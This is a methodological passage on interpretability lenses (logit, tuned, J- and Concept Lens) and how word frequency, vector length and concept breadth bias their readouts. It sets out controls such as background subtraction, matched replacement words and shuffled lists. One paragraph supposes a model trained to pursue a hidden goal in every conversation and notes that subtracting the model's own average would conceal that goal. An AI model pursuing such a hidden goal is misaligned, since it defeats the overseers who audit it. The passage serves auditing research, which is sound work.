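For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. A 4-bit gap means that the logit lens typically gives a token one-sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it, weighting tokens by how often the model predicts them. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias.

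Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, grouped tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia and recorded which group the top-ranked token came from at each layer. Tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early layers with the logit lens, whereas the ten most common tokens dominated them with the tuned lens. With the tuned lens, those ten made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third at the last. An analyst therefore can't assume that frequency affects scores in the same direction for every lens.

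The tuned lens has little bias by Belrose and colleagues' definition, but it still favours common words and can give them high background scores. An early activation contains little information about the context, so a lens trained to match the final output does best by returning something close to the model's average output. "The" makes up 4 to 5 per cent of the text, more than almost any other token, so it can rank first in many early readouts even though its probability is correct on average. These early rankings are also a poor guide to what the model will write. About 80 per cent of the first-layer predictions that came from the ten most common tokens had changed by the final layer.

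Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens's training had caused the effect. They retrained it with the weight of "the" in the loss cut to a thousandth of its usual value, which made the word's influence similar to that of a word outside the hundred most common. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, and they concluded that early activations do contain a guess based on word frequency. However, they reweighted only one word, and training on "of" and "and" at full weight may have led the lens to raise the scores of function words in general. The dispute has little practical importance for a candidate list, because a common word will score well on unrelated activations whether the preference comes from the activation or from the lens.

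In a 2026 test on GPT-2 small, a fixed preference for certain tokens strongly affected ranks. GPT-2's unembedding step adds a constant to each token's score, whatever the activation, and both the logit lens and the J-lens include these constants. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, the constants had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model predicted next. At the earliest layer, the median rank was 43 for the logit lens and 2,759 for the J-lens. Without the constants, the median ranks were 910 and 40,992.

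A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give a median rank of about 25,000. The J-lens's rank of 2,759 is far better than that, but it did worse than chance once the constants were removed. The logit lens still did far better than chance without them, so frequency explains only part of its result. These figures come from the earliest layer of a small model, where J-lens readouts are usually noise, and from a lens fitted on far fewer prompts than the thousand that Gurnee and colleagues used. They show that frequency can make a rank look informative, but they are not a fair measure of the J-lens at its best.

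A lens that always ranks filler such as commas and spaces highly can do well without using any information from the activation, because filler is often the next token. In the same test, setting all but the largest 1 per cent of the J-lens matrix's entries to zero made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Only nine different tokens ever ranked first across the 60 prompts, however, and all of them were filler. Counting how many different candidates ever rank first is a quick way to spot this problem.

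### Vector length

A word's frequency may also affect its scores through the length of its output vector. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the J-lens paper, raised this possibility when discussing the paper's evidence that models represent concepts in English by default. English tokens are more common than those of other languages, and their vectors may be slightly longer as a result. If activations vary equally in all directions, the standard deviation of a word's score is proportional to the length of its vector. Only extreme scores make a top-ten list, so words whose scores vary widely appear there more often, even if their average score is no higher.

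Small differences in vector length can greatly change how often a token reaches the top ten. If scores are normally distributed, a token needs a score about 3.54 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top ten of 50,257. For a token whose vector is 20 per cent longer than the others, that score is only 2.95 of its own standard deviations above the mean, so it will reach the top ten about eight times as often. Nanda raised this as a possible complication without measuring the vectors, and still thought the paper's evidence as a whole pointed towards English.

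He and colleagues guarded against the problem in a forced choice between a correct and an incorrect word, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In one analysis, they kept only pairs for which

|log(‖w₁‖ / ‖w₂‖)| ≤ 0.5

where w₁ and w₂ are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. This allows one row to be at most 1.65 times as long as the other. It limits the effect of length without removing it, since the calculation above needed a difference of only 20 per cent.

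### Concept breadth

Words with related meanings tend to score well together. He et al. decomposed the unembedding matrix into features, which are directions that groups of tokens share. An activation with a component along one of these directions shifts the scores of the whole group. The logit lens and the J-lens both end with the unembedding matrix, so their scores also shift in these groups.

One experiment used a list of 80 words. After a few animal words had appeared in the model's input, animal words that had not yet appeared also scored high. A high score for "horse" before that word has appeared shows only that the topic is animals, or that the model predicts more of them.

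Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave models questions with fixed options. When Llama 3 8B had to label a text's sentiment as positive or negative, "neutral" ranked among the top few tokens in its middle layers, although it was not an option. On multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B raised all four option letters to the top ranks in roughly the first half of its layers and selected one of them later. An analyst who finds "B" near the top of a middle layer may therefore have learned only that the model is answering a multiple-choice question.

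Some candidates are so broad that they rank highly almost everywhere, like the template-lens words that Gurnee and colleagues deleted because they ranked highly on many irrelevant transcripts. The template formula subtracts an average activation only when building the template. *Template lens*, which describes a small public version for Qwen3.6-27B, calls each template a linear discriminant, meaning a direction that separates the activations just before a word from the average. The researcher then scores new activations without subtracting the average from them, so each word keeps its own background score, as it does with the J-lens. The larger public lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* scores words by cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both vectors. This prevents long templates from getting larger scores but doesn't remove the differences in background.

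Deleting a broad word prevents false hits on it, but also prevents correct ones. Breadth can also be informative, because a word may come up across many topics that have something in common. For example, J-lens readouts on poems, jokes, crossword hints and other ambiguous text can contain Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean", and these phrases play a causal part in how the model works out the context. It is often better to keep a broad word and record how often it reaches the cut-off on unrelated text, so that readers can judge each hit against that rate.

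### Easy and hard distractors

Breadth also affects how difficult a forced choice is. Suppose the correct answer is *dog* and the other candidates, the distractors, are *hammer*, *violin* and *cloud*. Any activation related to animals will favour *dog*, whether or not it contains anything specific to dogs. If the distractors are *cat*, *horse* and *cow*, the general animal component raises all four scores, so it doesn't help distinguish *dog* from the others.

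A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Let the score for *dog* be the sum of a category component of 3, a specific component of 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score for an unrelated distractor is only noise, while the score for a distractor from the same category is the category component plus noise. The table gives the probability that *dog* beats a single distractor.

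| What the activation contains | Unrelated distractor | Same-category distractor |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" | 99.8% | 76% |
| "Animal" only | 98.3% | 50% |

With an unrelated distractor, the decoder's score is almost the same whether or not the activation contains anything about dogs. A decoder could score 98 per cent on such a test while only guessing which animal it is. A distractor from the same category tests whether the activation contains information about dogs specifically, although the decoder's accuracy will be much lower.

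The right distractors depend on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a model is thinking about algorithms, testing *sorting* against *weather* and *furniture* is reasonable. If the claim is that the model chose mergesort, the list needs to include *quicksort* and *heapsort*. Distractors can also be too close to the correct answer. If the list contains both *search* and *lookup*, a wrong answer may only mean that the decoder picked the other name for the same idea.

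### Different names for the same answer

Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, measured how much the names of answer options matter. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice questions with options coded A, B, C and so on, and got its answers by comparing its final-layer scores for those codes. After training, they changed only the codes, keeping the text of the questions and options the same. They tested the model on Belebele, a reading comprehension test with four options per question, and on a small set of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

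| Codes | Belebele, 900 questions | MMLU subset, 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uppercase letters, as in training | 76.1% | 48.8% |
| Number words | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Lowercase letters | 67.4% | 40.0% |
| Symbols | 59.3% | 32.5% |
| Lowercase letters, after training a separate model on them | 69.2% | 41.2% |

The change between training and testing could explain part of the drop, but the model trained on lowercase codes scored only 1.8 points higher on Belebele than the one tested on them without that training. It still scored 6.9 points below the uppercase model. The two models were equally accurate on the kinds of question used in training. Rastogi and Saravia attribute the advantage of uppercase letters to what the language model had learned about answer codes before fine-tuning.

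They also trained a readout that compares a vector for the question with a vector for each option, without using codes. It scored 66.3 per cent on Belebele. Reading codes scored ten points higher than this with uppercase letters but seven points lower with symbols, so which method looks better depends on the choice of codes.

This experiment used a model's output layer, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for a lens on a middle layer. But we have good reason to expect an effect there, since a lens also scores particular tokens. A low score for *search* is weak evidence that the model isn't searching, because *lookup* or *find* might have scored well on the same activation. An analyst can try several names for each concept, but should choose them before looking at the results. Otherwise, the results can influence the choice of names, and the analyst has to repeat that choice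 in every shuffle.

### Subtracting the background score

One correction is to subtract each candidate's average score on other activations. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of this in *The First Impression Problem* to look for traces of a model's first guess during its reasoning. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to count how often a letter occurs in a word. They first made it answer each question 64 times without reasoning and treated the most common answer as its guess. Then they collected 100 questions for each guess from 1 to 5 and let the model reason in full.

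At every layer and position, they used the logit lens to look for five Chinese tokens meaning "one" to "five" of something. They counted how often each token's probability exceeded 0.1, skipping positions where the model was about to write one of the five. Raw counts would be hard to interpret because the token for "one", 一个, is also an everyday way of saying "a". So they converted the counts in each group of questions to shares and subtracted the average across groups:

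Δr(g, v) = r(g, v) − [r(1, v) + … + r(5, v)] / 5

Here r(g, v) is the share of number v in the group whose guess was g. If 一个 is common in every group, the subtraction cancels its high average. Each group then had a positive value for its own guess, and the two largest values were always for the numbers closest to that guess.

The average includes the group under study, so Δr is four-fifths of the difference between that group and the average of the other four. This makes the effect look slightly smaller but can't reverse it. The shares within a group add up to one, so when one number's share rises, others have to fall. A negative value for "five" therefore doesn't mean the model ruled out five.

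The result is good evidence against the explanation that some numbers are more common, but weaker evidence that the lens detected the guess itself. The model writes interim counts as it reasons, and if these are higher for questions with higher guesses, they could produce the same pattern. Neighbouring numbers also rose together, which suggests that the readout captures the rough size of the guess better than its exact value.

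Subtraction corrects for the average score but not for differences in how much scores vary. A second option is to divide by the standard deviation as well:

z(w) = [s(w) − m(w)] / sd(w)

where s(w) is the score on the activation of interest, and m(w) and sd(w) are the mean and standard deviation of the word's scores on background activations. In the hypothetical example below, the raw score, the subtraction and the z-score each give a different winner.

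| Candidate | Raw score | Background mean | Background standard deviation | After subtraction | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sorting* | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **1.6** | 0.8 |
| *hashing* | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | **2.4** |
| *search* | **4.1** | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Search* has the highest raw score because it scores well on everything. *Sorting* rises furthest above its own average, but its scores vary so much that a rise of 1.6 is unremarkable. The rise for *hashing* is smaller but much more unusual. The z-score is therefore a sensible choice when vectors differ in length, though it can exaggerate tiny changes in a word whose background score hardly varies. An analyst should choose one of these methods in advance, since trying all three gives three chances of finding the desired answer.

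The choice of background matters as much as the formula. Subtracting a background of recipes and news stories removes a word's general popularity, but *sorting* may still score highly on any text about programming. Subtracting a background of other programming problems also removes what those problems have in common, so the remaining score is closer to evidence about the individual problem.

### Dividing by a prior

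Similar corrections exist for language models used as classifiers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) replaces the text to be classified with a content-free input such as "N/A", records the probability of each label, and divides the label probabilities for real inputs by these values. Suppose a model gives *positive* a probability of 70 per cent and *negative* 30 per cent for a review, but 80 and 20 per cent for "N/A". The ratios are 0.875 for *positive* and 1.5 for *negative*, so the corrected answer is *negative*.

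Such a preference can last through most of a model's layers. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia-6.9B, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer, whatever the correct answer was. A forced choice between these two words at a middle layer would mostly return "positive".

Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, dealt with a related problem. A model has to divide its probability between different ways of expressing the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", so a correct answer can get a low probability because a synonym takes most of it. Their score compares an answer's probability after the full question with its probability after a short neutral phrase from the same type of task:

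score(y) = log [P(y | question) / P(y | neutral phrase)]

An unusual way to express an idea has a low probability in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio doesn't penalise it for being unusual. However, the correction doesn't add the probabilities of synonyms together, so "PC" can still take probability away from "computer" if it is especially likely after this question.

Both methods are background subtraction, because dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms. Each uses a single neutral input or phrase as the background instead of an average over many activations. They therefore need little compute but are sensitive to the choice of input, because "N/A", for example, may have associations of its own. With a lens, an analyst can easily average over a few hundred neutral texts, and should do so at the layer being decoded, because Gupta and colleagues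 found that the preference for common words changes with depth.

### Frequency-matched controls

A frequency-matched control keeps the scores fixed and replaces the candidate words with equally common ones, usually using many replacement sets. If the real list gets 30 hits and the replacement sets typically get 28, frequency explains nearly all of the result.

Frequency isn't the only property worth matching. When He and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognise word categories in the unembedding matrix, they matched the control tokens on:

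- frequency in a sample of text
- number of characters
- length of the token's row in the matrix, after subtracting the average row
- whether the token begins with a space
- whether it is a special token, such as an end-of-text marker
- its type, for example lowercase word, capitalised word, number or punctuation.

The average row adds the same amount to every token's score, so it can't affect the ranking. The relevant length is therefore that of a token's row after subtracting the average row. Spacing matters because models usually use different tokens for "sort" at the start of a word and "sort" inside a longer one, and these tokens occur in different places.

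For each category, they drew 20 random sets of tokens and shuffled the labels 20 times, both within bins defined by these properties. At the start of training, the median accuracy for real categories was close to that of the controls. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th-percentile thresholds of both controls. By chance, only about two would be expected to exceed even one of them. The median accuracy was above the median threshold by 0.170 at step 512 and 0.272 at the end of training. A classifier given only the matching properties could predict some categories well early on, but from step 512 the median accuracy of the real classifiers was higher. In a stricter test that kept variants of a word together, 32 categories exceeded the original thresholds at step 512 and 34 from step 1,000, although the researchers did not recompute the thresholds.

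Frequency, length and spelling therefore can't explain why the output vectors of animal words resemble one another. Concept breadth could still explain a decoder's hits, and the result shows why, since words in the same category share directions in the matrix while random replacements have no meaning in common. The study tested the words' output vectors, not activations, so it doesn't show whether a model represents animals on a given prompt.

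Testing both explanations requires two sets of replacement words. For a list containing *sorting*, *hashing* and *search*, the first set could be equally common words on unrelated subjects, and the second could be other programming terms, such as *parsing*, *caching* and *printing*. If the real list scores higher than only the first set, the activations may be about programming in general. If it scores higher than both, the activations probably contain something more specific.

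Matching replacements on many properties leaves few words to choose from. Five properties with five bins each make 3,125 combinations, which is an average of about 16 tokens per combination in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the tokens are spread very unevenly. He et al. loosened the match when a bin was empty. The most common words may have no good match, since the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia text. An analyst should report how closely the replacements match and leave extremely common words off the list where possible.

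### When a correction removes real signal

A common word is sometimes the right answer. In the GPT-2 test, the target was the model's own next prediction, which is often a word like "the". GPT-2 uses the constants that favour common tokens to make that prediction. Removing them lowered the rank of correct answers partly because those answers were common. The drop therefore shows how much the lenses relied on the constants, but it doesn't show that relying on them was a mistake.

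Bayes' rule makes the trade-off clear:

P(concept | activation) ∝ P(activation | concept) × P(concept)

Dividing by a prior removes the last factor and leaves the evidence from this particular activation. Suppose 60 per cent of a set of problems call for sorting and 20 per cent for hashing, and an activation is twice as likely on a hashing problem as on a sorting one. The corrected decoder chooses *hashing*, but *sorting* is still the better guess, by odds of 3 to 2, because sorting problems are three times as common. The corrected score is the right one for testing whether an activation carries evidence of hashing. Keeping the prior gives the most correct guesses, provided that it reflects how common the concepts are and not just how common their names are.

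A background set can also contain the concept under study. Suppose the score for *sorting* is 5 on sorting problems and 1 on all others, and the score for *search* is 5 on search problems and 1 on all others. If 60 per cent of the background problems are sorting problems and 20 per cent are search problems, the background means are 3.4 for *sorting* and 1.8 for *search*. A sorting problem that scores 4.5 for *sorting* and 3 for *search* then has corrected scores of 1.1 and 1.2, so the subtraction wrongly puts *search* first. Using equal numbers of problems of each type, as Dang and colleagues did with their five groups, avoids this error by giving both words the same background mean.

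The loss is greatest for a concept that is always present. If training has given a model a hidden goal that it pursues in every conversation, words for that goal may score highly on all of its activations. Subtracting the model's own average would remove these high scores completely, as if they were background. The analyst would need to measure the background on a model without the goal, ideally the same model before the training.

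## Tests with a known hidden concept: what shuffling shows

To test whether a decoder names the right concept, researchers need problems where they already know the concept and it appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output. Multi-step questions have this property. For example, a model asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon can retrieve 74 and 6 but writes only 80, so a decoder that returns 74 and 6 can't have copied them from the prompt or the output.

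### Hidden arithmetic over rows of dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, researchers put questions like this to the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and told them to answer without written reasoning. They inserted filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Filler carries no information, but it gives a model more positions at which to compute, and it often raised accuracy. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54 to about 72 per cent on sums such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31 to 61 per cent on chains of simple equations.

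The researchers then applied the logit lens at the filler positions in the second half of the layers. At each layer and position, they subtracted each token's average probability across examples, which removes much of its background score. They added up the remainders, kept the 50 tokens with the highest totals, and gave them to a judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge had to say which number or thing the model was thinking about, without seeing the question or the model's answer.

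For the shuffled control, the judge received the list from a different example of the same task, with the same model and filler. The table gives results for DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, on questions the model answered correctly.

| Hidden concept | Judge and rule | Own list | Another example's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved number (350 examples) | Haiku, first guess | 74.6% | 0.6% |
| One retrieved number (350 examples) | Sonnet, first guess | 84.3% | 0.6% |
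| Two retrieved numbers (244 examples) | Sonnet, both in first two guesses | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| Name of a chemical element (236 examples) | Sonnet, first guess | 86.4% | 0.4% |
| Name of a capital city (218 examples) | Sonnet, first guess | 69.3% | 0.5% |

In the first row, shuffling the lists cut Haiku's correct answers from 261 to 2. The original score therefore can't be explained by the judge guessing numbers typical of the task, or by the same few numbers being on every list. Both advantages survive the shuffle, since the judge still reads a real list from the same task, and together they added less than one point. They added more under a looser rule that counted any of ten guesses. Haiku then scored 96.6 per cent with the right lists and 4.3 per cent with the wrong ones.

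The judge sees only the list, so giving it another example's list is equivalent to scoring its existing answers against the wrong problems. This equivalence would no longer hold if the judge also read the question, as an auditor might well allow. The judge could then work out 74 and 6 from the question whatever list it received, so its accuracy would stay high after a shuffle. The shuffled score would include everything the judge can infer by itself, and only the improvement over that score would be evidence about the activations.

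### What the judge can infer from a list

A list can help the judge even if it doesn't contain the answer. One list printed in the paper begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" in sixth place. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93, so a judge that knows some chemistry could get both numbers from the names, which a question about the two elements has to include. Replacing the list removes both the names and the numbers, so accuracy collapses whichever the judge was using.

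The earlier test, which replaced the correct numbers with random ones, distinguishes between these. On DeepSeek V3, Sonnet scored 39.2 per cent in that test, well below its 82.3 per cent with complete lists (pooled over several kinds of filler) but far above the shuffled scores. For the claim that the activations contain the numbers themselves, the fair baseline is therefore about 39 per cent, not zero. That figure may be too low, because the random numbers could have misled the judge, or too high, because number words such as the Chinese for "number five" may have stayed on the lists.

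Scoring without the judge avoids the problem. The two correct numbers were the two highest-ranked numerals in 35.2 per cent of cases on DeepSeek V3 and 74.1 per cent on Kimi K2. These successes don't depend on inference by the decoder, because a linear map followed by sorting can't work out facts such as the atomic number of boron.

The equations are an even better test because they contain no names to reason from. In one example, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the question asks for twice *cad* minus 29. The prompt contains 50 and the output is 129, but the intermediate values 100, 79 and 158 appear in neither. The researchers checked how often each of these quantities ranked among the top five numerals across 1,824 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved.

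| Quantity | Value in the example | Own list | Another example's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, given in the prompt | 50 | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| First product | 100 | 41.8% | 1.7% |
| Middle variable | 79 | 94.8% | 1.3% |
| Second product | 158 | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Final answer | 129 | 65.0% | 0.6% |

The middle variable, which the model had to compute, was the easiest to find, and the starting value was the hardest. If the lens mainly picked up traces of the prompt, the starting value should have been the easiest. Adding a judge changed the results by about one point. Traces of the prompt do appear elsewhere in the study, though. When the lens missed the retrieved fact in a sum like the one about Mozart, the top numeral was the other number in the question 39 to 69 per cent of the time.

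Wrong answers provide a further check. On sums of two atomic numbers, the correct total was among DeepSeek V3's top two numerals on 21.7 per cent of the questions it answered correctly and 2.0 per cent of those it got wrong. The question determines the total in both groups, so a readout that reflected only the question would not produce this difference. Both atomic numbers were in the top two more often when the model was wrong (55.4 against 34.0 per cent), partly because the total rarely took one of the two places. On most of its errors, the model seems to have retrieved the atomic numbers but not added them. The total is weaker evidence of a hidden concept than the atomic numbers are, because on correct trials it is also the word the model is about to write.

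The study also measured the effect of subtracting a background. With dots as filler, the subtraction raised Sonnet's accuracy on two numbers from 73.8 to 82.4 per cent. With counting as filler ("1 2 3" and so on), numerals were part of the background as well as the answers, and the subtraction lowered Haiku's ten-guess accuracy from 90.6 to 79.1 per cent.

### Finding a candidate and ranking it

Numbers have an obvious candidate list, but Gong and colleagues tested their Concept Lens on concepts of two to four tokens, which could be almost anything. They used 2,400 fill-in prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In one prompt, the blank is the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the hidden concept is "black hole". GPT-5.5 wrote the prompts in pairs, with each pair about the same kind of property of two different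 concepts. Automatic checks removed any prompt that named its concept or answer.

The method first proposes candidates by having the model complete high-ranking tokens from a lens, such as "black", with the prompt in view. It then ranks them by deriving a direction for each candidate from a separate text that mentions it and comparing that direction with the activation under study. The ranking includes the whole vocabulary as well as the candidates. Under the researchers' measure, Rank@10, a trial succeeds if the hidden concept reaches the top ten at any layer in a middle band fixed beforehand.

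The researchers ran the method with the J-lens and with the R-lens, a variant meant to work better in early layers, and compared both with a template lens. They then repeated the test with the correct concept added to the candidates at every layer. All figures are percentages of the 2,400 prompts.

| Model | J-lens | R-lens | Template lens | J-lens, concept supplied | R-lens, concept supplied | Template lens, concept supplied |
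|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 95.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 90.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| Average | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 74.0 |

The first three columns mostly measure whether the right name was available. The template lens's fixed list of 38,400 concepts included the correct one for only 25.7 per cent of prompts, so the lens could not have scored higher than that, however good its directions were. When the correct concept was on the list, it reached the top ten 77 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A list of 12,800 entries, about the length that Gurnee and colleagues used, would have included only 10.8 per cent of the concepts.

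Supplying the concept removed most of the J-lens version's lead over the template lens on only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, where the lead fell from 23.0 to 2.5 points. On Qwen3.6-27B the lead was small before and after (1.2 and 1.6 points), and on the three smaller models it was still between 21 and 26 points with the concept supplied. The template lens had the harder task in this comparison, because its concept had to compete with tens of thousands of other stored concepts as well as the vocabulary.

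The model is given the prompt in the proposal stage, so success there provides little evidence about the activation. That evidence has to come from the ranking. When Gong and colleagues left out the lens and had the model propose candidates from the prompt alone, the share of prompts for which it proposed the right concept fell from 63.6 to 43.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. It fell only from 75.5 to 70.6 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B, and it rose from 43.0 to 61.7 per cent on Qwen3.6-27B.

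As a baseline for the ranking, the researchers calculated how often the hidden concept would reach the top ten if candidates and vocabulary were in random order at every layer. It would do so for 0.14 to 0.33 per cent of prompts when the concept is supplied, and for at most 0.08 per cent in the full procedure. The real rates are hundreds of times higher, but this null hypothesis is very easy to reject, because a concept that merely fits the topic of the prompt would also beat a random order.

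A more demanding comparison ranks the same candidates by how likely the model is to write them after the prompt, without looking inside the model. This test used only prompts for which the model had proposed the right concept by itself. The R-lens version put that concept in the top ten more often than likelihood did on every model. The margin was 98.3 against 70.6 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 14 points on Gemma-3-12B, but only 1.9 to 3.8 points on the three largest models. On Qwen3-14B, likelihood put the right concept first more often than the lens did, 32.7 against 20.1 per cent. The comparison also favours the lens, which could succeed at any of 26 to 52 layers, while likelihood gives one ranking per prompt, so a margin of two or three points might come from the extra attempts.

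### The same candidates with a different activation

Even if the correct concept ranks highly when it is supplied as a candidate, a wrong concept might have ranked just as highly. Gong and colleagues tested this on the paired prompts by pooling the candidates for both prompts, keeping every candidate's direction fixed, and changing only the activation.

Let C and D be the hidden concepts of the two prompts, h_C and h_D the activations, and G_C(h) the score of C on activation h. A pair counts as correct if both of these differences are positive:

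m_C = G_C(h_C) − G_D(h_C)

m_D = G_D(h_D) − G_C(h_D)

Suppose each concept has only a background score, b_C or b_D, that doesn't depend on the activation. Then m_C = b_C − b_D and m_D = b_D − b_C. These can't both be positive, so no pair can be correct. Coin tosses would get 25 per cent of pairs right. The actual figures were 85.5 to 98.5 per cent, which is very strong evidence against background scores as the explanation. A paired test like this needs no estimate of the background and no matched words.

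When the concept was ranked against the full vocabulary and all the pooled candidates, it reached the top ten for 60.5 to 87.0 per cent of prompts with its own activation, and for 0.7 to 10.1 per cent with the partner's activation. Wrong concepts of the same general kind therefore rarely rank as highly as right ones.

The results are weaker as a forced choice among the pooled candidates. The right concept came first for only 5.1 to 13.3 per cent of prompts. It was in the top ten for 61.0 to 88.2 per cent, but each pool held at most 50 candidates, so a random order would put it there at least 20 per cent of the time. With the partner's activation, the top-ten figure was 1.0 to 10.9 per cent, which is below chance. The partner's activation favours the partner's candidates and pushes the others down, so an activation from an unrelated third prompt would be a better baseline. The low first-place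 rates may be partly due to near-duplicates, since the competing candidates are the model's own suggestions for the same two prompts.

These figures describe favourable cases. A pair qualified only if the model had already proposed the right concept for both prompts, which left 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs. The researchers also chose one layer per model where early checks had shown a clear signal.

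Changing the activation also changes every trace of the prompt it carries, so the paired test can't rule out prompt leakage. An activation that contained only "gravity" and "traps light" would favour "black hole" over most other concepts and pass the test, even if the model had never inferred a black hole. Ruling out leakage takes a different kind of experiment, such as swapping one concept's direction for another's inside the model.

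Another test used 37 pairs of concepts that share their first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". A direction for the first token alone scores both concepts equally, so it gets no pair right. Concept Lens got 26 pairs right on Qwen3.6-27B and 25 on Llama-3.3-70B, so its directions contain more than the first token. Averaging the directions of all of a concept's tokens was right for 14 of those 26 pairs on Qwen and 17 of those 25 on Llama. These comparisons may exaggerate Concept Lens's advantage because they leave out the pairs it got wrong, and the average may have been right on some of those.

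Calling the hidden concept "known" is also a problem. Researchers know which concept a person would use to get from the prompt to the answer, but a model might take another route. Gong and colleagues rewrote 759 of the pairs as questions or instructions that ended with a request for only the answer, keeping the descriptions, concepts and answers the same. On Gemma-3-12B, the J-lens version still put the concept in the top ten for 43 to 56 per cent of these prompts. On Qwen3-14B, it did so for 0.3 to 4.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent on the original set. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept under these instructions. The lens may instead have missed a concept that was there, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

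### Success at any layer

Counting a success at any layer raises the chance level. If a concept has to reach the top k of V entries at any of L layers, and the order at each layer is random and independent of the others, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − k/V)^L

For Llama-3.1-8B, with about 128,000 tokens and a band of 26 layers, a top-ten rule gives a probability of 0.20 per cent, the same as the reference value Gong and colleagues calculated. The table shows how the probability changes with the rule.

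| Rule | Probability of success by chance |
|---|---|
| Top 10 of 128,000 tokens at one layer | 0.008% |
| Top 10 of 128,000 tokens at any of 26 layers | 0.2% |
| Top 100 of 128,000 tokens at any of 26 layers | 2.0% |
| Top 10 of 128,000 tokens at any of 26 layers and 20 positions | 4.0% |
| Top 10 of a list of 50 candidates at any of 26 layers | 99.7% |

An any-layer rule is therefore fairly harmless when a concept competes with the whole vocabulary at one position, but useless when it competes with a short list. Scores at neighbouring layers are similar, so the true probabilities are lower than these. High background scores raise them. A word that reaches the top ten on 2 per cent of unrelated activations at each layer would reach it in at least one of 26 independent layers 41 per cent of the time.

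Measuring the chance level is better than calculating it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a group of experiments in which a model was asked to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence. A trial counted as positive if the target was the top J-lens token at any layer and any position. This rule gives the target many chances to count, since even 25 layers and ten positions make 250 readouts. Without the instruction, the target appeared in almost no trials. That baseline used real activations and the real target words, so it includes any background scores those words have.

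For mental arithmetic, however, this baseline is too weak. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout showed "nine" in later layers and then "seven". When it had to count the characters in a line of 40, "forty" appeared together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". An instruction to calculate may bring up numbers in general, which a model that isn't calculating would not be expected to produce. Suppose five different small numbers reach the top somewhere among the 250 readouts, and the correct answer is equally likely to be any of 20 numbers. The rule would then count a success 25 per cent of the time even if the model never found the answer. Scoring each trial against another trial's answer would reveal this, because the numbers would still appear but would match only by chance.

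*Reading Between the Dots* reports that a J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 raised the scores of all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the layers. To keep this from affecting the results, the researchers ranked integers only against other integers, since a shared increase doesn't change their order. The J-lens and the logit lens then performed almost equally well. At the best layer and position for each number, the J-lens found one addend in 77.5 per cent of cases and the other in 59.8 per cent, compared with 78.7 and 57.8 per cent for the logit lens.

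### Named algorithms

Algorithm names are harder to test than numbers. A prompt fixes the value of *cad* in the equations, but a model may not sort to solve a problem that people would solve by sorting. A model may also use a method without its name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read the same passage after one of two questions. "Past" appeared in the J-lens readouts when the question was when the events took place, but never when the question was what the next word would be, even though the model correctly continued in the past tense. If the same is true of algorithms, the absence of "sorting" from a readout is poor evidence that a model isn't sorting.

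Concept Lens comes closest to naming algorithms with a pair of counting problems given to Qwen3-14B, both of which have the answer 6. At layer 32, the readout favoured "combinations formula" for one problem and "permutations without repetition" for the other. Gong and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and a single pair can't establish a success rate. Prompt leakage could explain the difference, because the two kinds of problem differ in whether order matters, and a reader can normally tell that from the wording. The two phrases may also describe the type of problem rather than a procedure that the model carries out, since someone can recognise a permutation problem and then solve it by listing the six arrangements.

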